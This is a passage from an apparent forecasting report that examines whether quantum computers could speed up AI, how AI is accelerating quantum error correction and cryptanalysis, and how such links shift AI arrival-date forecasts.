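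Many proposals therefore assume quantum random access memory (QRAM), which could look up many stored items at once in superposition. In the leading design, each lookup activates only a few components. But the memory still needs at least one component for every item, and correcting errors in all of them would cancel the advantage of activating so few. Gundlach and colleagues think reliable QRAM may be as hard to build as the quantum computer itself, or even infeasible.

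Reading out the answer is slow too. HHL leaves its solution in the amplitudes of a quantum state, and each measurement reveals only a little about them. This is fine if the user wants one summary number, such as an average, but training a neural network has to produce every weight. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights, and reading them out at 10⁴ a second would take more than two years.

A speed-up can also disappear when someone finds a better ordinary algorithm. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products that was exponentially faster than any known ordinary method. It relied on data stored in a structure that a quantum computer could load quickly. Two years later Ewin Tang noticed that the same structure lets an ordinary computer pick entries at random, with larger entries more likely to be picked. A modest number of these samples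 was enough to make similar recommendations, which removed the exponential advantage. Researchers have since matched several other quantum learning algorithms in the same way.

Experimental claims have not held up much better. *Recent quantum runtime (dis)advantages* (2025) re-examines several of them and finds no practical runtime advantage on current machines. In one case the quantum algorithm needed exponentially fewer lookups, but a well-tuned GPU program still finished sooner.

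### The break-even point for a quadratic speed-up

Quantum computers are also very slow at each operation. Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020), in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, estimate the time for a Toffoli gate, a three-qubit operation that quantum computers use to carry out ordinary logic. Error correction runs in rounds of about one microsecond, and a Toffoli gate takes 5.5 × d rounds, where d measures the strength of the protection. With d = 30, the time is

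30 × 5.5 × 1 microsecond = 165 microseconds

which allows about 6,000 gates a second. In their chemistry forecast, Gundlach and colleagues use a round figure of 10⁴ logical operations a second for a quantum computer and 10¹⁵ operations a second for an Nvidia H100 chip.

Suppose a job takes N steps on the chip and √N steps on the quantum computer. The two finish together when

N ÷ 10¹⁵ = √N ÷ 10⁴

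This gives √N = 10¹¹, so N = 10²². The chip needs 10²² ÷ 10¹⁵ = 10⁷ seconds, or about four months, for a job of this size, and it is faster than the quantum computer on any smaller job.

At 10⁶ logical steps a second, the break-even job shrinks to 10¹⁸ steps, which take the chip about 17 minutes. The time falls this sharply because it equals

chip speed ÷ (quantum speed)²

so a quantum computer that is 100 times faster breaks even 10,000 times sooner. Babbush and colleagues think that preparing many gates in parallel could make the machine 10 to 100 times faster, at a high cost in qubits. A speed of 10⁶ is therefore at the optimistic end for this design.

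The calculation favors the quantum computer by assuming that a step takes the same number of operations on both machines. A chip can multiply two numbers in one operation, while a quantum computer may need thousands of Toffoli gates to do the same. Comparing the quantum computer with a single chip also favors it. At the cloud prices that Gundlach and colleagues cite, renting a small quantum processor costs more than renting a thousand H100s for the same time. The table shows how much these assumptions matter.

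| Ordinary chips | Logical operations per second | Logical operations per step | Time to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁴ | 1 | 4 months |
| 1 | 10⁶ | 1 | 17 minutes |
| 1,000 | 10⁶ | 1 | 12 days |
| 1 | 10⁶ | 1,000 | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 10⁶ | 1,000 | 32,000 years |

Adding quantum computers would speed up a search proportionally less than adding conventional chips. A thousand chips can finish a search a thousand times faster than one chip, but a thousand quantum computers running Grover's algorithm would finish only about 32 times faster than one quantum computer, because the number of steps each needs scales with the square root of the number of items it has to search.

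Babbush and colleagues also work through a real optimization problem with 512 variables. One step takes 440 milliseconds on the quantum computer and 7 nanoseconds on a single core of an ordinary processor, so the quantum computer would have to run for 320 days to match that core. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) similarly concludes that ordinary hardware is still faster and cheaper for Bitcoin's hash function.

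AI developers rarely run searches large enough to benefit from Grover's algorithm. According to the survey by Gundlach and colleagues, a search for training settings must cover about 10²⁴ possibilities before the algorithm offers an advantage. The largest search they know of in deep learning tried several hundred. The algorithm also fails easily if the result of each trial is partly random, as training results usually are.

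With a larger speed-up, the quantum computer would break even sooner. If it needed only the fourth root of N steps, it would break even with one chip in less than half a second at 10⁴ steps a second, or in 77 minutes if every step took a thousand logical operations. *Threshold for Fault-tolerant Quantum Advantage with the Quantum Approximate Optimization Algorithm* (2025) analyzes a speed-up of this size for 8-SAT, a type of logic problem. Nobody has shown such a speed-up for training neural networks without restrictive conditions on the network or its data.

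### Matrix multiplication

A faster way to multiply matrices would help AI most, because training and running neural networks consist mainly of matrix multiplication. The usual method takes about N³ steps to multiply two N × N matrices, while a quantum method takes about N² steps, or more if the result has to be precise. In a large language model such as Llama 3 405B, N is about 16,000. At that size the chip would take 4 milliseconds and the quantum computer 7 hours. They would take the same time at N = 10¹¹, where both would need more than twice the age of the universe.

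Gundlach and colleagues also project improvements in quantum hardware, and under almost all of their assumptions the quantum method does not beat the classical one before 2050. More qubits hardly help, because the machine reaches its time limit before it runs out of qubits. They think faster designs, such as photonic quantum computers, could change this conclusion if QRAM develops as well.

OpenAI has proved that the best possible exponent for the number of steps in an ordinary algorithm is exactly 9/4, as Aaronson (2026) describes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. Most researchers had expected ordinary algorithms to eventually get close to N² steps, which would have removed even the theoretical quantum advantage. With an exponent of 9/4, a quantum advantage of N^(1/4) can survive, but for N = 16,000 that is a factor of 11, which is negligible because a quantum computer performs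 each step 10¹¹ times more slowly.

### The Aaronson-Ambainis theorem

In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved a conjecture that limits where exponential quantum speed-ups can occur. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed it in the late 2000s. PSI's research system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run.

PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains the theorem by counting how many times a computer looks at its input, a long string of 0s and 1s. An ordinary computer reads one bit per look, while a quantum computer can spread each look over many positions in superposition. The theorem applies to yes-or-no questions about random strings. If a quantum computer answers such a question with T looks, an ordinary computer can predict its answer for most strings with a number of looks that grows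 no faster than a fixed power of T. The quantum computer might still need many fewer looks, but not exponentially fewer.

The argument uses the fact that the quantum computer's probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits of the string. PSI gives this example, where each x is 0 or 1:

0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

An ordinary computer can learn a lot by reading x₄ alone. The probability lies between 0.1 and 0.4 if x₄ is 0, and between 0.6 and 0.9 if it is 1. PSI proved that whenever such a polynomial varies appreciably, at least one bit has a substantial influence on it, however long the string is. An ordinary computer can therefore keep reading influential bits until the rest hardly matter.

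Aaronson (2026) writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the theorem rules out only a type of speed-up that most experts already doubted. He was replying to commentators who took it to mean that quantum computers would never be useful. Shor's algorithm for factoring large numbers is unaffected because it exploits a repeating pattern, which random strings almost never contain. Simulations of physics and chemistry generally don't depend on looking up an unknown input. Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry showed in 2022 that exponential speed-ups are possible even on random inputs if the task is to find a solution rather than answer yes or no. Grover's quadratic speed-up is also unaffected.

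Text and images are far from random, so the theorem does not rule out an exponential advantage in learning from them. But a quantum algorithm would have to exploit their structure, and nobody has found anything in ordinary text like the exact repetition that Shor's algorithm exploits. The theorem should therefore hardly change a forecast about AI.

### A proved advantage in memory

The strongest proved quantum advantage in learning from ordinary data is a saving in memory. In *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026) study computers that receive examples one at a time and don't store them. They prove that a small quantum computer can learn to sort data into two classes or summarize its main pattern, and that an ordinary computer needs exponentially more memory to do as well from the same number of examples. The proof relies only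 on quantum mechanics, not on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard.

Their method, quantum oracle sketching, works without QRAM. In the simplest case, the computer has to learn a list of N answers, each 0 or 1. Whenever it receives an item whose answer is 1, it slightly rotates the part of the quantum state that represents that item, then discards the example. Every item comes up about equally often, so the small rotations for each 1 add up to a half turn, while the parts for the 0s stay unchanged. The rotations have the same effect as looking up the whole list in superposition.

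Zhao and colleagues estimated that fewer than 60 logical qubits could analyze movie reviews and gene activity in single cells as well as conventional methods that used 10,000 to a million times as much memory. They compared their method with general-purpose algorithms, so conventional programs written for these datasets might need less memory. *Four Ways to Stream* (2026) and *Exponential quantum space advantage in random data streams* (2026) are also about reducing memory use.

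The method is slow, however. The number of examples it needs is proportional to

N × Q² ÷ ε

where Q is the number of lookups that the quantum algorithm makes and ε is the error it can tolerate. If N is a billion, Q is 10 and ε is 0.1, the computer needs about 10¹² examples, ignoring constant factors. At 10⁴ a second, processing them would take more than three years. An ordinary computer could store a billion numbers in about four gigabytes, less than most laptops have. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary computer with enough memory may well be faster.

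AI data centers are short of memory, but they need it largely for model weights. A small quantum computer can't hold those, because n qubits can yield at most n bits of stored information. The method is better suited to cases where the data are too large to keep and the useful answer is small. The Large Hadron Collider, for example, keeps perhaps one in 100,000 of the particle collisions it records.

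Quantum Frontiers' *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI* makes the optimistic case for this work but acknowledges that the results don't imply any immediate use for large language models. It compares quantum AI today with machine learning before deep learning, when researchers relied on methods they could analyze mathematically because they lacked the computing power to try much else. Neural networks looked unpromising until researchers could run them on GPUs, so large quantum computers might lead to similar surprises. This is a good reason not to rule out quantum AI, but not a basis for estimating when it might arrive or how much it would help.

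### When a forecast would need a quantum term

The size of a quantum speed-up matters less than how much of the work it applies to. If a quantum computer did a share s of all AI training for free, the same budget would buy 1 ÷ (1 − s) times as much training. In the base case at the start, effective compute grows by 0.94 orders of magnitude a year, which gives these one-time gains:

| Share of training done for free | Gain in effective compute | Transformative AI arrives sooner by |
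|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1× | 18 days |
| 50% | 2× | 4 months |
| 90% | 10× | 13 months |

Faster clustering of training data would barely change a forecast, even if a quantum computer did it instantly. A quantum term would be worth adding if someone found a way for quantum computers to speed up matrix multiplication, or a new kind of model that learned as well as today's without using matrix multiplication.

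To justify the term, an experiment would have to show a quantum computer beating the best program on ordinary chips of the same cost, with the time for loading the data and reading out the result included. A mathematical result could be convincing before such a machine existed, but it would need to show a speed-up well beyond quadratic on realistic data, and either avoid QRAM or come with a credible way to build it. The forecaster could then estimate the date from the number of logical qubits required and the speed of their operations.

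To speed up AI, quantum computers would also have to arrive in time. Under METR's median forecast, AI will do almost all AI research by about 2032, when quantum computers might first beat the slowest of the ordinary chemistry methods. A forecast for the next ten years can reasonably leave out quantum training and inference, unless AI greatly speeds up the development of quantum hardware. It makes sense for a forecast that extends into the 2040s to include a small probability of a major discovery, because researchers may by then have spent years experimenting on large quantum computers.

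## Whether AI is speeding up quantum computing

Quantum computers could arrive sooner because of AI even if they do little for AI in return. AI already helps researchers correct errors, tune qubits and design algorithms. But Grover, Haile and colleagues (2026), in *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum*, find the least direct evidence of AI's help in the job they expect to take longest, which is building machines with enough qubits. Their paper combines AI and code-breaking quantum computers in one model. (Noel Grover is not the Lov Grover who devised the search algorithm.)

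### Decoding errors

A quantum computer looks for errors in the physical qubits that make up a logical qubit by repeatedly checking whether small groups of neighboring qubits are still consistent with each other. It can't read the physical qubits directly, because measuring them would destroy the information they hold. A superconducting chip does a round of checks about once a microsecond.

The decoder is an ordinary program that works out which errors probably caused the results. Suppose qubits A, B and C should all match, and one check compares A with B while another compares B with C. If only the A–B check fails, A has probably flipped. B and C both flipping would give the same result, but two errors are less likely than one. Real codes have many more checks, and the checks are sometimes wrong, so the decoder has to weigh a huge number of possible explanations.

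Google researchers described AlphaQubit, a neural-network decoder, in *Nature* in 2024. They trained it on simulated errors and then on data from Google's Sycamore processor. It made about 6 percent fewer errors than the most accurate conventional decoder and 30 percent fewer than the best fast one, but it was too slow to keep up with a superconducting chip. Its successor, AlphaQubit 2, appeared in December 2025 and needs less than a microsecond per round for codes up to distance 11. A code with distance d can correct any (d − 1) ÷ 2 errors, so a distance-11 code can correct any five.

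Google's 2024 tests of its Willow chip give a good idea of what a better decoder is worth. Each time the researchers increased the distance by two, the logical error rate fell by a factor of 2.14 with a neural-network decoder and 2.04 with a conventional one. At distance 7, the error rates were 0.143 and 0.171 percent per round. Suppose a long calculation can tolerate one error in a trillion rounds. The surface code, the code Google used, needs about 2d² physical qubits for each logical qubit. Extending the results to that error rate gives:

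| Case | Error reduction per step | Distance needed | Physical qubits per logical qubit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional decoder | 2.04× | 67 | 8,900 |
| Neural-network decoder | 2.14× | 62 | 7,800 |
| Neural-network decoder and half as many physical errors | 4.28× | 32 | 2,100 |

The neural network reduces the size of the machine by about 12 percent, while halving the physical error rate reduces it by almost three-quarters. The choice of hardware can matter even more. Grover and colleagues report a factor of about 12 per step for Quantinuum's trapped-ion computer, Helios, which uses a different code. But each round on a trapped-ion machine takes at least a thousand times as long.

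Decoders also have to be fast, because some steps of a calculation can't begin until the decoder has interpreted the previous results. Google's real-time decoder for Willow took around 60 microseconds to respond. Learned decoders could help a lot, but distance 11 is far below the distance of about 60 in the example.

### Tuning devices and designing circuits

Qubits drift out of tune as their surroundings change, and operators usually have to stop the computer to recalibrate it. In 2025, Google researchers used the error checks as a signal for a reinforcement-learning program, which adjusted the controls during error correction. When they deliberately made the device drift, the program made the logical error rate 3.5 times as stable. It also improved on settings that human experts had already tuned.

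So far, better calibration has mainly helped by keeping quantum computers close to their best performance for longer. It could be more valuable than better decoding if it greatly reduced physical errors, but it can't remove errors caused by defects in the materials.

AI can also find circuits that need fewer operations. Operations called T gates require extra resources because the usual error-correcting codes can't perform them directly. Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor-Quantum, published in 2025, learns to remove T gates by treating the task as a game. For one type of multiplication used in cryptography, it found a method similar to Karatsuba's algorithm, a well-known shortcut from the 1960s. A circuit with fewer operations reduces the work for every machine that runs it, without any change to the hardware.

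Much of the remaining work in quantum computing is ordinary programming, where AI probably helps most. In September 2026 a team at the AI company Cognition used its coding system to factor RSA-260, a 260-digit challenge number, on conventional chips. The team used an existing algorithm, and Grover and colleagues estimate that AI made the project four to eight times faster. AI might speed up the development of software for controlling quantum computers by a similar amount. It would do much less to speed up making a new quantum chip and cooling it for testing.

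### The shrinking machine needed to break RSA

A cryptographically relevant quantum computer is one large and reliable enough to break the public-key encryption now in wide use. The usual benchmark is RSA-2048, which an attacker could break by factoring a 2,048-bit number.

In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that a quantum computer with 20 million physical qubits could factor a 2048-bit RSA integer in eight hours. In 2025 Gidney reduced the estimate to under one million qubits running for less than a week. In 2026 the startup Iceberg Quantum estimated that fewer than 100,000 would be enough, less than 1/200 of the 2019 figure.

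Part of the first reduction came from letting the machine run longer. Twenty million qubits running for eight hours is 6.7 million qubit-days, while one million running for a week is 7 million. Gidney's figures are upper limits, so the real total is somewhat lower, but qubit-days changed much less than the number of qubits. The reduction still matters because a machine with a million qubits should be far easier to build than one with 20 million.

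AI probably contributed almost nothing to the fall in the estimate between 2019 and 2025. Gidney credits three methods developed by human researchers, which are approximate arithmetic that needs fewer logical qubits, denser storage for idle qubits, and a more efficient way to prepare the special states that T gates require. He also kept the 2019 assumptions about error rates and speed, so better calibration and decoding of real devices could not have lowered the estimate. The fall is therefore better evidence of what people can do without AI than of how AI could bring the date forward, although Grover and colleagues cite it as an example of the latter.

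Iceberg's further reduction relies mainly on a more compact family of error-correcting codes, which require connections between distant qubits that are difficult to build on a flat chip. An October 2026 estimate by the French company Alice & Bob is even lower, at 22,593 qubits running for about three days, but it assumes qubits that avoid one type of error for about 100 years. The measured time for a single qubit of this kind is 22 seconds. AI may have helped with some of the 2026 designs, since many researchers now use it, but Grover and colleagues do not separate AI's contribution from that of people.

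In March 2026 Google moved its deadline for replacing its own vulnerable encryption from 2030 to 2029. Days later, its researchers estimated that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break 256-bit elliptic-curve encryption, another common method, in minutes. Google attributed the earlier deadline to progress in quantum hardware, error correction and estimates of how large a machine is needed to break encryption. The deadline is for finishing the replacement, with some margin for safety, and is not a prediction that a code-breaking machine will exist in 2029.

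### When four requirements must all be met

Grover and colleagues divide the work of building a code-breaking machine into four parts. For each part, they calculate

years needed = ln(F) ÷ (A × r)

where F is the improvement still required, r is the current growth rate and A is how much AI speeds up that growth. With no speed-up from AI, A is one:

| Requirement | Improvement needed | Growth per year | Year ready |
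|---|---|---|---|
| Number of logical qubits | 1,000× | 3.0× | 2032 |
| Decoder speed | 60× | 2.7× | 2030 |
| Physical error rate | 3× | 1.5× | 2029 |
| Efficiency of error correction | 3× | 1.5× | 2029 |

The machine has to meet all four requirements, so its arrival date depends on the slowest. If AI doubled the pace of decoder improvement, decoders would be ready in 2028, but the machine would still arrive in 2032. If AI instead made the number of logical qubits grow twice as fast, there would be enough of them in 2029, but decoder speed would delay the machine until 2030 unless AI accelerated that too.

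The growth rate for logical qubits comes from IBM's published plans. IBM could miss those plans, and the table would then be too optimistic even without AI.

For the number of qubits, Grover and colleagues use a central AI factor of 1.3, which brings the date forward to about 2031. But they also say the factor should be 1 wherever nobody has measured a speed-up, and they acknowledge that direct evidence is weakest for this requirement. By their own rule, the central estimate should arguably include no AI effect.

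AI could still bring the date forward by reducing the number of logical qubits required. At the assumed growth rate, halving that number saves ln(2) ÷ 1.1 years, or about seven and a half months. Better circuits could therefore matter more than faster decoders, though neither makes qubits easier to manufacture.

### How much the dates depend on chosen numbers

The paper's main charts come from a second model, which adds the effects of hardware and AI:

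C = α × H + β × S

C is how much faster an attack has become since 2026, measured in factors of ten. H is progress in quantum hardware, and S is progress in attack methods found by AI. The weights α and β set how much each speeds up attacks on a particular type of encryption. Grover and colleagues chose these weights by judgment. For RSA, α is 0.92, and β is 2.55 in the scenario with the strongest AI.

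In 2026 every attack starts at 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 320 years, and the model counts it as feasible when it takes a month. That requires C to reach 3.585. For hardware, the equation is

H = 0.34 × (1.2^(t − 2026) − 1) ÷ 0.2

where t is the year, so each year adds 20 percent more progress than the one before. Hardware alone makes the attack on RSA feasible in mid-2032. In the strongest AI scenario, S rises slowly from 2026 and then much faster after AGI arrives in 2028, which moves the date to mid-2029. By then, AI accounts for about 60 percent of C.

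Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Assumption | Hardware alone | With the strongest AI |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 2032.5 | 2029.5 |
| AI's weight (β) halved | 2032.5 | 2030.4 |
| AGI arrives two years later | 2032.5 | 2030.6 |
| Hardware progress accelerates by 5% a year instead of 20% | 2035.3 | 2029.7 |
| The attack starts out ten times slower | 2033.5 | 2030.1 |

The dates look fairly stable because every row keeps the same basic structure. They are also determined by a starting time of 320 years, which Grover and colleagues use for every type of encryption so that the charts share a scale. This figure is not an estimate of how long an attack on RSA would take today. The simulations vary the other main inputs 40,000 times but keep this one fixed, so the resulting probabilities look more precise than they should.

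With hardware alone, the simulations give a 95 percent chance of a feasible attack on RSA by 2035. *Quantum Horizon*, a forecast by Gershteyn and Alber, gives about a one in six chance by 2035 and a 60 percent chance by 2050, though it also uses expert surveys and covers the encryption behind Bitcoin and Ethereum. The two forecasts' median dates are more than a decade apart, while AI changes the RSA date by three years. A forecaster would therefore gain more from better evidence about quantum hardware than from a more detailed model of AI's contribution. Everyone who wrote the paper works for or advises EnQuanta, which sells products that protect against quantum attacks, so they have a financial interest in early dates.

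The model's dates for newer encryption are much less well supported. For ML-KEM-1024, a standard designed to resist quantum computers, the strongest AI scenario gives 2031.9, compared with a median of 2048.7 without AI. The difference of almost 17 years comes from assuming a breakthrough. About 95 percent of the required progress in the AI scenario comes from AI discovering better attacks, and Grover and colleagues know of no method that would achieve this.

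### A quantum algorithm found by AI

Four weeks after the latest revision of that paper, Anthropic published a new quantum attack, with machine-checked proofs, on the mathematics behind ML-KEM. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that the company found the attack with unreleased Claude models and shared drafts with cryptographers and the US government on November 16.

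ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures, both rely on lattices. A lattice is a regular arrangement of points in hundreds of dimensions, and the security of these systems depends on how hard it is to find certain points. To keep keys short, the designers built the lattices from blocks with a repeating algebraic structure, which the new attack exploits.

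For a fixed number of blocks of size n, the attack's running time grows roughly like n raised to a multiple of log n. In the simplest case, where the exponent is exactly log₂ n, doubling n from 256 to 512 multiplies the running time by about 130,000, from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. If the running time were 2ⁿ, the same doubling would multiply it by 2²⁵⁶. The new attack is therefore an enormous improvement for very large blocks.

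The standards, however, keep the block size n at 256 and increase security by adding blocks instead of enlarging them, so the attack requires much more computation. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, says in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. By comparison, Grover and colleagues put the best earlier quantum attack on the largest version of ML-KEM at about 2²³² operations, which is already far out of reach.

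The panel expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will make real systems easier to break. It recommends continuing the move to the new standards and choosing their highest practical security levels. NIST (2026), the US agency that issued the standards, remains confident in them and urges organizations to adopt them faster. Anthropic has become somewhat less confident in the long-term security of their mathematics. Its other three papers strengthened the case for lattices without the repeating structure, though these are slower to use.

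This is good evidence that AI can discover quantum algorithms, and AI has had other success in cryptography. In July 2026 an Anthropic model found a hidden symmetry in HAWK, a proposed signature system. The resulting attack doesn't need a quantum computer. It lowered the estimated number of operations needed to break one version from about 2¹⁵⁰ to at most 2¹⁰⁸, and HAWK's designers withdrew the system from NIST's selection process.

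The lattice result doesn't bring a useful quantum computer any closer, because it doesn't make one easier to build or reduce the size needed for any practical task. But it suggests that the usefulness of quantum computers could change much faster than their hardware. A company may need years to build a machine with ten times as many qubits, while an AI system might take only weeks to find an algorithm that needs a tenth as many. A model that only extrapolates qubit counts would miss such a change.

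AI could also make quantum computers less important for code-breaking by finding attacks that run on ordinary chips. In early December 2026, US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The agencies described this as a threat alongside quantum computing and said it was not immediate or widespread. They did not publish the discoveries. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the accompanying advice that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought. If Valsorda is right, AI may weaken one of the main targets of quantum code-breaking before a quantum computer can break it.

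### Shared money, engineers and factories

Shared funding could make progress in AI and quantum computing speed up and slow down together, as it can with AI and chips. Google, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon work on both, and in 2025 Nvidia's venture arm invested in the quantum companies PsiQuantum, Quantinuum and QuEra.

A simple example illustrates the effect. Suppose a boom and a slump are equally likely. In a boom, AI and quantum computing each have a 40 percent chance of reaching some milestone by 2032, while in a slump each has a 10 percent chance. Each field's overall chance is 25 percent. A forecaster who treated them as independent would put the chance of both at 0.25², or 6.25 percent. The correct figure is

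0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 8.5 percent

even though neither technology affects the other.

Competition for people and money would have the opposite effect. If quantum computing's chance were 10 percent in an AI boom and 40 percent in a slump, the chance of both would be only 4 percent. Engineers who write control software or design chips can often work in either field, and AI companies can usually pay more. Physicists who specialize in building qubits are harder to replace and have fewer obvious jobs in AI, so the competition probably affects some parts of quantum computing much more than others.

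AI and quantum computing don't currently compete much for factories. AI chips need the most advanced production lines, whereas superconducting qubits have much larger features and companies make them in small numbers. PsiQuantum makes its photonic chips at GlobalFoundries, which doesn't produce the most advanced AI processors. The fields would compete more if quantum computers needed large numbers of conventional chips for control and decoding. A neural-network decoder that runs on AI accelerators, for instance, would add to demand for those scarce chips.

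AI might also reduce the demand for quantum computers. If neural networks become accurate enough at predicting how molecules behave, drug and materials companies will have less reason to pay for quantum simulations. Investors might then put less money into quantum hardware, even as AI makes the hardware easier to design.

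## How coupling changes arrival dates and preparation time

In the base case, effective compute grows by 0.94 orders of magnitude a year: 0.48 from algorithms, 0.30 from spending and 0.16 from chips. Links between AI and hardware change these rates, and rerunning the calculation with the new rates shows roughly how far each link could move the arrival date. The results below are illustrations rather than forecasts, because the gaps, delays and speed-ups are round numbers.

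### If AI speeds up chip progress

Suppose that AI doubles the pace of chip progress after two years, a delay close to the 27 months that a new design needed in the earlier example. Effective compute grows by 1.88 orders of magnitude in the first two years, as before, and then by 1.10 a year. A gap of four orders of magnitude closes in

2 + (4 − 1.88) ÷ 1.10 = 3.9 years

instead of 4.3. The effect grows with distance:

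| Gap (orders of magnitude) | Chips on a fixed trend | Chips twice as fast after two years | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 years | 2.1 years | 1 week |
| 4 | 4.3 years | 3.9 years | 4 months |
| 8 | 8.5 years | 7.6 years | 11 months |
| 12 | 12.8 years | 11.2 years | 19 months |

Near-term arrival dates hardly change, because the faster chips arrive late and chips account for only a sixth of the growth. Even if AI quadrupled the pace of chip progress, the gap of four would still take 3.5 years to close.

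Doubling is already a generous assumption. If transistor density kept improving at its current pace, AI would have to make chip design improve more than four times as fast to double the total rate of improvement. The last row also requires chips to improve by more than three orders of magnitude in 11 years, but Forethought expects only about two orders of magnitude from current manufacturing methods. The 19-month figure therefore probably depends on a new manufacturing technology as well as faster research.

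### If compute runs short

Coupling can also delay arrival. If spending stops growing after two years, effective compute grows by only 0.64 orders of magnitude a year after that, and the gap of four orders of magnitude closes in about 5.3 years. If algorithmic progress then also halves because researchers lack compute for experiments, growth falls to 0.40 orders of magnitude a year and arrival moves to about 7.3 years. The two slowdowns together delay arrival by three years, about nine times as much as doubling chip progress would advance it.

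The halving is a guess. Under the stricter rule behind the compute-slowdown forecast, algorithmic progress is proportional to the growth of compute, which would fall here from 0.46 to 0.16 orders of magnitude a year. Arrival would then take 8.5 years.

A slump makes AI's help with chips much more valuable:

| What happens after two years (gap of four) | Chips on trend | Chips twice as fast | Time saved |
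|---|---|---|---|
| Spending keeps growing | 4.3 years | 3.9 years | 4 months |
| Spending stops growing | 5.3 years | 4.7 years | 8 months |
| Spending stops growing and algorithmic progress halves | 7.3 years | 5.8 years | 18 months |
| Spending stops growing and algorithms follow compute | 8.5 years | 5.2 years | 39 months |

In the last row, better chips also speed up algorithms by giving researchers more compute for experiments. Leaving this chip feedback out of a near-term forecast makes little difference if the forecaster expects the investment boom to continue, but could make the forecast wrong by years if they expect a crash.

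Slower growth also stretches the late end of published forecasts. The AI Futures Project told a reader that compute and human labor grow more slowly in the later years of its model. The same uncertainty about how much progress is still needed therefore covers more calendar years.

### Correlation and the chance of an early date

Suppose that a forecaster expects eight orders of magnitude of progress by some date. Compute and algorithms each contribute part of this, each with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. If the correlation between them is ρ and the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the total has a standard deviation of

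√(1 + 1 + 2ρ)

The median stays at eight whatever the correlation is, but the odds of other outcomes change:

| Correlation | Standard deviation of the total | Chance of at least 10 orders | Chance of at least 7 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.00 | 2% | 84% |
| 0 | 1.41 | 8% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 12% | 72% |
| 1 | 2.00 | 16% | 69% |

Going from no correlation to perfect correlation doubles the chance that transformative AI arrives by that date if it requires ten orders of magnitude, but lowers the chance if it requires only seven. A government that plans only for the median date would notice no difference, but one that wants to prepare for an early arrival would find the risk twice as high.

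The correlation could also be negative, for instance if labs that run short of chips work harder on efficiency. The example exaggerates the effect for chips alone, because chip progress is much less uncertain than algorithmic progress. With standard deviations of 1.5 for algorithms and 0.5 for chips, the chance of reaching ten orders of magnitude rises from 10 percent with no correlation to 13 percent at a correlation of 0.5 and 16 percent at 1. A forecaster adding only one correlation should probably choose the one between spending and algorithms.

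### Forecasts in late 2026

Forecasts moved further in November 2026 than most of these adjustments would move them. METR had examined Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other labs. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent messier work.

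If benchmark scores track effective compute, we can use these figures directly in the base case. The gap of four closes in 3.9 years at 1.1 times the old pace, 3.0 years at 1.4 times, 2.1 years at twice the pace and 1.5 years at 2.9 times. The uncertainty in this measurement therefore matters about seven times as much as doubling chip progress.

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts the most. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that can replace all of a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only slight changes. Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. A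 company with AI at roughly this level would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the group, had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

They started from METR's guess that AI causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and estimated that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, close to 2^0.8. Under their model, such a large effect by November had less than a 4 percent chance, even with Kokotajlo's settings. They then kept only the simulations that reached 1.7 in November, and in these the median arrival date for the superhuman researcher is February 2027. Requiring the simulations to also match an estimate of 1.2 for May makes the date later, because it rules out many runs in which AI's contribution was growing faster. Simpler extrapolations mostly gave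 dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. Mowshowitz also separates milestones that people often confuse, such as when a system exists, when it affects the physical world, and when people lose the ability to change the outcome.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
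|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | Median 2047 |
| Same survey | Full automation of labor | Median 2116 |
| Prediction markets and compute-based models, according to Sarma and colleagues | AGI | 2030s |
| METR's simplified model, February 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research | About 2032 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, according to Mowshowitz | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
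| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Surprising if nothing close exists by the end of 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

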